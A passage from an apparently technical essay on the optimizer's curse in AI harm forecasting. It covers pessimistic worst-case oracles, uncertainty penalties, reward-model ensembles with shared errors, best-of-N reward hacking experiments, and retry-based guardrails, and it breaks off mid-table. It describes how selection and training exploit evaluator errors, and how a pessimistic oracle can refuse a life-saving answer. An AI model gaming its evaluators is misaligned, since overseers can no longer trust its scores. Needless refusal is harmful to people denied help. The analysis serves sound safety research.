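*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the bound, makes a broader objection about checking realizability. Someone would have to verify that the list includes a theory that describes the world correctly in all the detail relevant to harm. For a system that answers questions about anything, the paper argues, this amounts to verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The paper still describes the theorem as a real advance and realizability as the next thing to work on.

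The charge of circularity is too strong in one respect, because knowing that the truth is somewhere on a list requires much less information than knowing which item it is. In the committee example, everyone knows that one member is right, so they can use the highest prediction as an upper limit.

The best reply is to make the list of theories so broad that nobody needs to check it subject by subject. For this breadth, Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely on the range of natural language, mathematics and computer code. They also appeal to the Church–Turing thesis that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. If the world follows rules that a program could simulate, a correct theory is on the list even if no human has thought of it.

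This answers the objection for an ideal forecaster, but less well for one developers could build. A trained neural network may never represent most of the theories its designers allow in principle. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper lists partial theories as a related open problem, because a complete theory of the data would usually be too large to work with. A practical forecaster would therefore need bounds based on partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

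### If the true theory starts with a small prior

A broad list also makes the prior probability of each theory small. The 2026 paper assumes a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If describing the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior might be $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, $\alpha$ would have to be below $8 \times 10^{-33}$.

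With such a small $\alpha$, almost every theory that the data have not ruled out stays in the set. Consider a copy of the true theory with an added clause saying that releasing a particular new answer will poison a city. If the clause takes another 30 bits, this theory stays about a billionth as probable as the true one until somebody releases the answer, because the two make the same predictions until then. A billionth is far more than $8 \times 10^{-33}$, so the theory stays in the set and the answer gets the worst possible score. Every other untried answer gets the same score for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data there is.

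One remedy is to collect data first and use the resulting probabilities as the new prior. If the true theory has reached a probability of 50% by then, $\alpha$ can be just under 0.005 for the same 1% chance of failure. The theory about the poisoned city is then excluded, while a simple theory on which an untested by-product is toxic would be kept if the evidence left it a probability of, for example, 10%. That is about the right amount of caution. But operators don't know which theory is true, so they can't check whether its probability has reached 50%.

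Keeping more than one theory that fits the data can also be useful. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which $H$ means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well. With a small enough $\alpha$, both probably stay in the set, and a system that respects both will avoid actions that cause harm and also corrupt the records. An average over the theories might give most of the weight to the wrong one. In the solvent case, the pessimistic forecaster would count a poisoning as harm even if no hospital diagnosed it.

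### Searching for the worst theory

Even with a suitable $\alpha$, the forecaster has to find, for each candidate answer, the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the probabilities of the theories. They suggest training a neural network to propose cautious theories, but leave efficient search as an open problem.

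Taking the maximum over theories protects against selection effects only if the forecaster finds the maximum. If the search misses the worst theory for some answers, their scores are too low, and the rule tends to select them.

The errors become more dangerous if the system that proposes answers learns from the forecaster's ratings. Training would then reward it for any kind of answer the forecaster wrongly rates as safe, whether or not anyone intended this. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that a proposer has not learned to find such errors in a learned risk estimator, but they do not have a solution.

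### The cost of caution

Pessimistic estimates favour familiar answers. Plausible theories mostly agree about a process with fifty years of accident records, so its highest predicted harm is close to the average, but they disagree about a new process, whose highest predicted harm may be far above what is likely. Suppose every plausible theory predicts that the established process does 1 unit of harm, and all but one predict that a new process does 0.3 units. The exception predicts 4. A company that assumes the worst picks the established process and, if the other theories are right, causes more than three times as much harm as it needed to.

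If the oracle releases only answers whose worst-case harm is below a fixed limit, it will refuse many questions. If it must release something, it will tend to choose the blandest answer that meets the usefulness requirement.

Refusing to answer can be the harmful choice, as with the child who has swallowed a poison. Suppose the child has a 90% chance of dying without treatment. Under a theory with 95% probability, the antidote that the oracle would name cuts this to 5%. Under another, with 5% probability, the antidote raises it to 95%. In the worst case, answering increases the chance of death by 5 percentage points, while silence counts as zero, so an oracle following the rule stays silent. Averaged over the two theories, answering would have reduced the chance of death by about 80 points.

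A different worst-case rule, which minimizes the greatest regret, gets this example right. An option's regret under a theory is how much worse it is than the best option under that theory. The greatest regret is 5 points for the answer and 85 points for silence, so the oracle gives the answer. But under this rule, any plausible theory in which silence leads to disaster could push the oracle into releasing something dangerous.

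### Pessimism with a mentor

To reduce overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. They take the idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an idealized agent that learns from rewards. The agent selects theories from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across those theories is highest.

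Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it can let a mentor act in its place. The mentor may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

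Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls toward zero. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads always gives twice the reward. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if the designers have not thought of it. For a given event $E$, the probability of this is at least

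$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E \, w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true theory. The number $c_E$ is the prior probability, relative to the true theory, of a copy in which all rewards stop forever once $E$ happens. As long as $E$ has not happened, the data can't tell the two theories apart. If the agent keeps the copy in its set, every plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

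The copy works like the theory about the poisoned city. The same mechanism that blocked the oracle's harmless new answers here prevents catastrophes that nobody has described. Preventing unprecedented events also takes extreme pessimism. If $w$ is 50% and $c_E$ is a billionth, a 99% guarantee requires the agent's theories to cover all but about five trillionths of its total belief.

Milder pessimism can be more useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real, and that people very often miss such patterns. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which preparing for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

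For an oracle, the mentor could be an expert who answers in its place when the worst case looks too bad. The chemical company would then get a process engineer's answer instead of a refusal. The expert wouldn't have to judge the oracle's drafts, which matters if the drafts are illegible. Under the theorem, it is enough that the expert's own answers don't cause the catastrophe.

This works less well for the questions people would most want to ask a very capable oracle, because an expert may have no useful answer to them. The proofs also describe only long-run behavior. Cohen and Hutter could not give a tractable algorithm for a powerful agent or say how long it takes to reach the mentor's level, so a company could not calculate how many questions its engineers would have to answer before the oracle reached their level.

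## Penalizing uncertainty and measuring it with ensembles

A forecaster that assumes the worst plausible theory has to search for that theory separately for every candidate answer. A cheaper correction is to add something to the predicted harm of an answer when the forecaster is unsure about it. Let $\hat\sigma_i$ be the forecaster's stated uncertainty about answer $a_i$, which is its own estimate of how noisy $\hat h_i$ is, expressed as a standard deviation. The rule then releases the answer with the lowest penalized score,

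$$S_i = \hat h_i + k\,\hat\sigma_i,$$

where $k$ sets the size of the penalty. With $k = 0$ this is the ordinary harm-minimizing rule. Shrinkage also makes noisy estimates less attractive, but it needs a prior for how harmful each kind of answer is. The penalty needs only the noise.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the penalty adds the same amount to each of them and changes nothing.

### The solvent question with a penalty

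In the solvent example, the noise is very unequal, at 0.2 for the 100 established processes (true harm 1) and 1.5 for the 100 new catalysts (true harm 3). If the forecaster states these noise levels correctly, the penalty has the following effect:

| $k$ | Expected lowest score, established | Expected lowest score, new catalysts | Chance that a new catalyst wins | Expected true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
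| 0 | 0.50 | −0.76 | 99% | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.24 | 3% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 3.74 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

With $k = 1$ the two groups nearly tie, and with $k = 2$ the company almost always gets an established process.

But if the oracle's search turns up a million new catalysts instead of 100, the lowest prediction among them falls to about −4.3. With $k = 2$, the lowest score is then about −1.3, well below the best established process's score of 0.90, and more than 300 of the new catalysts also score below that process. The penalty that worked for 100 candidates fails here, even though the forecaster's uncertainty estimates are still perfectly accurate.

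### How large the penalty has to be

Without a penalty, the lowest of $n$ predictions is on average $\kappa_n\sigma$ too low. For $n$ answers with true harm $h$ and noise $\sigma$, the expected lowest score with the penalty is therefore

$$h + (k - \kappa_n)\,\sigma.$$

If $k$ is smaller than $\kappa_n$, noise still makes a group of answers look better than it is. If $k$ equals $\kappa_n$, the penalty cancels the effect of the noise. Since $\kappa_n$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ and grows at roughly that rate, $k$ has to grow at that rate too. If $k = \sqrt{2\ln n}$, it is about 3.0 for 100 candidates and 5.3 for a million.

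A smaller penalty can be enough if the noisier answers are also much more harmful. With equal numbers of established processes and new catalysts, $k$ only has to exceed $\kappa_n - 1.54$, which is about 1 for 100 of each and 3.3 for a million of each. But to use the smaller penalty, the developers would have to know how much more harmful the new catalysts are.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a more general result that also contains the square root of the logarithm. It applies to a system that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, where the errors in the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Apart from any error common to all the candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. When the system writes new drafts after seeing the scores of earlier ones,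 this limit holds only if the errors on the new drafts are still centred on zero and no more variable than before.

Developers who want a guarantee for a single question, rather than on average, need a slightly larger penalty. A normal error falls more than $k$ standard deviations below zero with probability at most $e^{-k^2/2}$. With $n$ candidates and $k = \sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)}$, the chance that any score is below the true harm of its answer is at most $\delta$. For the 200 solvent answers and a 1% chance of failure, $k$ is about 4.5. Unless that failure occurs, the released answer does no more harm than its score. The worst-case bound over theories also limits harm to the score, but the bound from the penalty gets looser as the number of candidates grows.

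The logarithm depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the developers know only the standard deviation of the errors, a guarantee for the 200 answers requires a $k$ of about 141.

A large penalty also excludes good answers. Suppose one new catalyst has a true harm of 0.2 and the same noise as the others, 1.5. With $k = 4.5$, its score averages about 6.9, while the best established process scores about 1.4. The company would miss a process that does a fifth of the harm. If laboratory tests cut the noise for that catalyst to 0.2, its average score would drop to about 1.1 and it would usually win. The penalty therefore makes it worth testing promising answers, if someone can test them without releasing them.

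### When the stated uncertainty is too low

The forecaster has to estimate $\hat\sigma_i$ as well, and it can get this wrong. The error in the penalized score is

$$S_i - (h_i + k\sigma_i) = e_i + k\,(\hat\sigma_i - \sigma_i).$$

An answer can score low because its harm or its uncertainty is underestimated, and the rule favours answers with either error. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the uncertainty estimates as well as the harm forecasts. Increasing $k$ makes the rule less sensitive to errors in predicted harm but more sensitive to errors in stated uncertainty.

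If the forecaster reports an uncertainty of 0.2 for every new catalyst when the true noise is 1.5, a penalty with $k = 2$ adds 0.4 to the score of every answer on the list. The lowest scores are then −0.36 for the new catalysts and 0.90 for the established processes. Because the penalty is the same for all 200 answers, a new catalyst is chosen as often as it would be without a penalty, whatever the value of $k$.

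Far fewer mistakes can be enough. Suppose the forecaster states the right uncertainty for most of the new catalysts and reports 0.2 for 13 of them. The expected lowest score among those 13 is

$$3 - 1.67 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \approx 0.90,$$

which ties with the best established process. With a thousand candidates of each kind, about 16 such mistakes produce a tie. The share of mistakes that the penalty can tolerate has fallen from 13% to less than 2%.

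The developers could add a second penalty for uncertainty about the uncertainty, but the forecaster would have to estimate that too. They need a way to measure uncertainty that doesn't rely on the forecaster's own estimate of it.

### Ensembles

One such measure is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of forecasters used together. Developers train the forecasters separately and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a sign that the evidence does not settle the question.

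Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the members' scores. Translated into harm, with $\hat h_{ij}$ as member $j$'s prediction for answer $a_i$ and $J$ members, the rule can use:

- the average, $\bar h_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \hat h_{ij}$
- the maximum, $\max_j \hat h_{ij}$
- the average plus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar h_i + k\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions around their average

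(Coste and colleagues use the variance for the penalty rather than the standard deviation, which punishes large disagreements more heavily.)

Suppose five forecasters predict harms of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 3.6 for a new process, and 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for an established one. Both sets average 1.0, so the average favors neither process. The maximum is 3.6 for the new process and 1.1 for the established one. The average plus twice the disagreement gives almost the same figures, so the established process is preferable under either of these rules.

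The highest of the five forecasts is high enough if at least one forecaster does not underestimate the harm, which is very likely if their errors are independent. A single forecaster with normal errors is too low by more than one standard deviation 16% of the time, but all five are too low by that much only about once in 10,000 answers. Taking the maximum resembles assuming that the worst plausible theory is true, but here there is no guarantee that any of the five forecasters is right.

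### Errors that the members share

Forecasters that learn from the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes. Split each member's prediction into the truth and two errors:

$$\hat h_{ij} = h_i + c_i + u_{ij}.$$

Every member makes the shared error $c_i$ on answer $a_i$, and only member $j$ makes the individual error $u_{ij}$. If all these errors are independent of one another and average out to zero, then, as Afrin and Shihab show,

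$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_i - h_i) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[d_i^2] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging therefore reduces only the individual errors, and disagreement measures only those errors. The forecasts for an answer can agree closely and share a large error, or disagree widely and have an average that is nearly right.

"Shared" here means common to all the forecasters, not common to all the candidates.

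The solvent example shows how much shared error matters. Each of the five forecasters in the ensemble has the same total noise as before, 0.2 on the established processes and 1.5 on the new catalysts. The table varies the fraction of the error variance that the members share. Its last two columns use $k = 2$ and the typical disagreement for each kind of answer.

| Shared fraction | Lowest average, established | Lowest average, new | With penalty, established | With penalty, new |
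|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.13 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 1.98 |
| 77% | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.52 | −0.61 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

If the forecasters share none of their error, averaging their forecasts is enough. If half the variance is shared, the average alone favours a new catalyst, but the forecasters disagree by about 0.95 on new catalysts and 0.13 on established processes, so the penalty corrects the choice. If 90% is shared, they disagree by only about 0.42 on a new catalyst whose average is typically wrong by 1.4, so the penalty is too small and the company gets the more harmful process. In practice the margins are narrower than in the table, because five forecasters sometimes agree by luck and the rule tends to pick the answers they agree on.

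Adding members does little to fix this. If $\rho$ is the shared fraction, $J$ forecasters reduce the noise in the average only as much as

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. With $\rho = 0.9$, five forecasters are worth 1.09 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.11.

The developers also can't find the shared error by studying the forecasts. If five members all predict a harm of 1, their forecasts are the same whether the true harm is 1 or 5, though in the second case they share an error of 4 units. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, the members' scores cannot reveal a shared error without outside information or further assumptions.

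An outside measurement of the true harm would help, but its own errors would be indistinguishable from an error that all the forecasters share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two measurements whose errors are independent of each other and of the forecasters' errors, and keeping only the part of the apparent error that shows up when the forecasts are compared with each measurement. For solvent processes already in use, the two measurements could be accident records and independent toxicity tests, but a process that exists only as a draft has no accident records.

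### Whether an ensemble would disagree about an illegible answer

An ensemble is most useful for illegible answers if its members fill gaps in their knowledge in different ways. Suppose one forecaster compares a new process with commercial solvent plants, another with plants in their first year, and a third with processes that have untested by-products. They would predict harms of 0.9, 3 and 5, and this disagreement would correctly indicate that the harm is unknown.

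Disagreement can also reveal a danger that each member usually overlooks. In the groundwater example, a forecaster that draws 20 explanations has an 18% chance of including the dangerous one. If five forecasters draw separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one includes it, the same as for a single forecaster with 100 draws, and its prediction then differs from the others. This helps less when the rule selects among many answers. With ten such processes, there is a 99% chance that all five forecasters miss the danger in at least one of them, and that process then gets the lowest score.

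If none of the ensemble's members can represent the route to harm, they agree. Five forecasters trained on the same chemical data that omits the by-product could all add up the harm they can trace and report 0.4. Five forecasters that consider each bank customer separately would all rate the advice to move savings as harmless. The missed harm is then entirely due to an error the members share, so the ensemble rates the answer as safe and reports little uncertainty.

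An ensemble therefore makes the uncertainty of some illegible answers visible, but it misses the blind spots its members share. How large these shared blind spots are in real systems is an empirical question.

### Experiments with reward models

A reward model is the closest well-studied analogue of a harm forecaster. Developers train it to predict how much people will like a language model's reply. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ replies and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If harm is the negative of reward, this is the harm-minimizing rule.

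Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens as $n$ grows. Asking people to rate enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies. They then selected replies with a proxy and scored those replies with the gold model.

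The gold score first rose with more selection and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The results fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the replies from what the language model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

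The fall matters because, as Gao and colleagues point out, normally distributed errors that are independent of the true reward can't cause it. Unequal noise could cause it, as in the solvent example, and so could long-tailed errors or errors that favour a particular kind of reply. Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the problem. Using a larger language model to write the replies hardly changed the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

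The same pattern has since appeared in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and finds that as the number of candidates grows, selection increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining and data, and differed only in random initialization and data order. They also ran a version with 25% of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they chose among up to 12,500 replies per question by the worst-case score, or by the average with a disagreement penalty, the gold score did not decline. It did decline when they used the plain average and the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles'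 gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those of single reward models at the end of the search.

This is the best result for uncertainty penalties, but the experiment favours them because its wrong labels are assigned at random and so don't all push in one direction. Human raters can consistently prefer something irrelevant, and then every reward model learns that preference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preference data from people for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining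 seeds scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked different summaries first more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same top-ranked outputs.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better. On the summarization task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unselected one 90% of the time when such an ensemble made the selection, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward model made it. The method of combining scores mattered less. Averaging the scores usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the lowest score generally did worse.

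But all five members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score well with the ensemble, the share of its replies in list form rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong way. They conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

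These failures came from training the language model against the ensemble, which gives it many chances to learn what the ensemble gets wrong. They would probably appear more slowly in an oracle that only filters drafts from a fixed language model. But a harm forecaster may have to rate a process unlike anything in its data, whereas a reward model was trained on many replies of the kind it judges.

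### Newer evidence on shared errors

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast an average of reward models improves as developers add models from different training runs. Averaging can remove only the errors that vary between runs, so its value depends on how much the models' errors differ.

Different models' errors seem to vary less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of such questions. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better forecasters would make fewer mistakes, but an ensemble of them might be worse at exposing the mistakes that remain.

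*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In the table, 77% is close to the point where the penalty stops working. Some of the correlation may be due to chance, since an event that surprises one good forecaster will surprise the others too. The questions also concerned events that the forecasts could not affect, and errors in forecasting what people will do with an unfamiliar answer might be more or less correlated.

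An ensemble can fail even in a subject where mistakes are easy to define. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school math problems from the judgements of several evaluators, without seeing the correct answers. Training was smoother than with one evaluator but eventually collapsed in the same way. The model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong, and the ensemble's score kept rising while accuracy fell.

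### Penalties without an ensemble

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how bad selection can get when developers know only the average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ of the reward model on ordinary replies. Best-of-$N$ selection can make any particular reply at most $N$ times as likely as it was before. The average squared error on selected replies can therefore be as high as $N\varepsilon^2$, and the loss from trusting the scores can be of the order of

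$$\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this size, up to logarithmic factors, occur in some cases. With a typical error of 0.05 and 100 candidates, the formula gives 0.5, while independent normal errors on equally good replies would cause an overstatement of only about 0.13. The square root of $N$ applies if the large errors are concentrated on rare replies, where one would also expect to find illegible answers.

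Their alternative draws a reply at random, giving more weight to replies with higher predicted rewards but limiting how much selection can favour any one reply. They prove that, for a fixed limit, the method guarantees a minimum level of performance however many candidates the system considers. In one test with school math problems, 8,192 candidates and a weak reward model, picking the top score reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The method is based on the assumption that rare replies are risky, and it doesn't estimate which replies the reward model is unsure about.

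Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do estimate this for each reply in *From Curiosity to Caution*, and their method is the closest match to the penalized score. They train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical replies. A reply with a large prediction error is probably unlike the typical ones, so the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reply's reward. This could catch replies on which the members of an ensemble would wrongly agree, because it directly measures distance from familiar examples.

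Yu and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model and up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the network only on school math problems (GSM8K), so harder math (MATH-500) and general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) show how well it carries over. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Reward only, best $N$ | Reward only, $N = 512$ | Reward with penalty, $N = 512$ | Penalty only, $N = 512$ |
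|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on the familiar task but only part of it on general reasoning, where the system did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical reply. An oracle could do the equivalent by ignoring the harm forecasts and giving the most conventional answer that passes the usefulness requirement. The typical reply to a math problem has a reasonable chance of being right, but typical-looking advice can still be harmful. For example, advice to move savings is harmful when a million people receive it.

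In all these experiments, the researchers could look up the right answer or a gold score, which they used both to measure the harm done by selection and to choose a suitable strength for the penalty. Yu and colleagues tried several weights, and accuracy on school math with 512 candidates ranged from 72.5% with a weak penalty to 81.0% with the best one. An oracle's operators can't tune $k$ this way for answers whose true harm they never observe. They could tune it on established processes, but the penalty matters least for those answers.

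More candidates can't make up for missing evidence either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model selection as a choice among replies with independent, normally distributed rewards, using $M$ comparisons between pairs of replies as evidence. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the chance that a given reply is relevant to the question, the true gain from selection is at most

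$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ limits how far selection may move from the original distribution of replies, so it corresponds to $d^2$ in Gao's curve. A gain of $3\sigma$ requires $2pM$ to be at least about 90, a gain of $4\sigma$ about 3,000, and a gain of $5\sigma$ about 270,000. If no comparison is relevant to the question, the limit is zero, no matter how long the search runs. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory assumes that we can learn nothing about one reply from another, which is too pessimistic for chemical processes that share steps.

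### Small changes with good evidence

Another approach divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting a multiple of it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) considers an organization that already assigns treatments and wants a better policy. The method trades off the expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error in a later test. The test uses past outcomes that the optimizer has not seen, reweighted to imitate the new policy. If the new policy is very different from the old one, few past cases are relevant and the standard error is large. The policy with the highest expected z-score therefore makes small changes to the existing one, mostly where the treatments clearly differ in effect and the outcomes vary little. Increasing the expected improvement further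 lowers the expected z-score.

A simple version for the solvent question would compare each answer with an existing process whose harm is known to be 1, and release the answer with the largest predicted reduction per unit of noise, $(1 - \hat h_i)/\sigma_i$. With 100 candidates of each kind, the best established process has an expected ratio of about 2.5 and the best new catalyst about 1.2, so the rule correctly favors an established process. With a million new catalysts, the best one has an expected ratio of about 3.5, and the rule favors it instead. The rule must therefore still account for the number of candidates searched, even though it divides by the uncertainty.

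Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem in the final evaluation by withholding the test outcomes from the optimizer. But their method assumes that the existing policy has sometimes given each treatment to each kind of person, so a company could use it only to choose among solvent processes that its plants already run.

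## Selecting less strongly: thresholds, random choice and fresh estimates

Developers can have the oracle search less hard for a low harm forecast, instead of changing the forecasts with penalties or ensembles. For example, the oracle could draft a single answer and release it if the predicted harm is acceptable, or it could pick at random from the half of its drafts with the lowest predicted harm.

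### A threshold for a single answer

Suppose the oracle drafts one process for making the solvent and releases it only if its predicted harm is below 0.5. The draft uses a new catalyst with a true harm of 3, and the forecast has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The forecast falls below 0.5 only if it is more than 2.5 units too low, which happens 4.8% of the time, so the threshold blocks about 95% of such drafts.

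As in Hu and Tang's case of a single answer compared with silence, the forecasts for the drafts that pass are far too low. If $t$ is the threshold and $z = (h - t)/\sigma$ is its distance below the true harm in standard deviations, the average underestimate among accepted answers is

$$\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(-z)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(-z)$ is the chance of passing. Here $z$ is about 1.67, so the average underestimate is 3.1 units and the average predicted harm of an accepted draft is about −0.1. The forecaster is right on average across all its drafts, but the threshold discards the ones whose harm it overestimated.

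A single draft with a threshold is still much safer than the harm-minimizing rule. The company receives a new catalyst 4.8% of the time and no answer otherwise, so the average harm is about 0.14 units per question. But the released answers would falsely appear in the operators' records to have slightly reduced harm.

### Retrying until an answer passes

A company that gets no answer will probably ask the oracle to try again. If the errors on successive drafts are independent, the chance that at least one new catalyst passes is 64% after 21 tries and 99% after 100. Retrying therefore amounts to searching through many drafts, even though the oracle never compares two of them.

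The result still differs from the harm-minimizing rule, because the oracle stops at the first draft that passes. The average underestimate stays at 3.1 units however many tries it takes, whereas the underestimate for the lowest of $n$ forecasts keeps growing with $n$. The level of the threshold matters more. Suppose each draft is equally likely to be a new catalyst or an established process (true harm 1, noise 0.2), and the oracle keeps drafting until one passes:

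| Threshold | Established processes that pass | New catalysts that pass | Chance that the released answer is a new catalyst | Expected true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99% | 16% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 1.2 | 84% | 12% | 12% | 1.24 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 7% | 31% | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 89% | 2.77 |
| 0 | almost none | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 3.00 |

The stricter thresholds lead to more harm. A threshold of 0.5 is below the true harm of every candidate, so a draft can pass only if the oracle underestimates its harm, and the oracle's errors are larger for the new catalysts. If the company tightened its threshold from 1.2 to 0.5 in response to an accident, it would more than double the expected harm of the answers it receives.

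These figures assume that the forecast for each draft has a new error. A reworded draft of the same process would get nearly the same forecast, so retrying with it would achieve little. But if the forecaster samples possible explanations at random, even an unchanged draft can pass on a second attempt. In the groundwater example, a forecaster that draws 20 explanations misses the danger 82% of the time, and in two attempts it misses the danger at least once 97% of the time. Operators could prevent this by storing the first forecast for each draft and reusing it.

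Developers could also set a separate threshold for each kind of answer. Hu and Tang derive the threshold that gives the best expected result for a single decision. Applied to a harm limit $c$, with a normal prior of mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their formula tells the oracle to release an answer only if

$$\hat h < c - (m - c)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

With a limit of 1.2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, an established process passes if its forecast is below about 1.21. A new catalyst needs a forecast below −2.85, which happens about once in 21,000 tries. This is a form of shrinkage, so it works only if the prior is right. Hu and Tang tried a similar rule on models that rewrite their own instructions. It improved isolated decisions on fresh data, mainly by making fewer changes. In complete runs with 16 reused test items, it ended about 2 percentage points below the simple rule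 of keeping whatever scored better, though that difference may be due to chance.

### A test of guardrails that allow retries

Some guardrails for AI agents predict the consequences of a proposed action, block it if it looks dangerous, and have the agent revise it, then check the revised action too. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents under this kind of guardrail with agents that had no predictions and agents that could request a prediction but were free to ignore it. The study used four language models, and by default the same model chose the actions and predicted their consequences. The two sets of tasks were digital office work and simulated household chores.

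The following scores, all out of 100, compare no predictions with the guardrail that blocks actions:

| Model | Following safety rules, digital tasks | Task completion, digital tasks | Tasks completed safely, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
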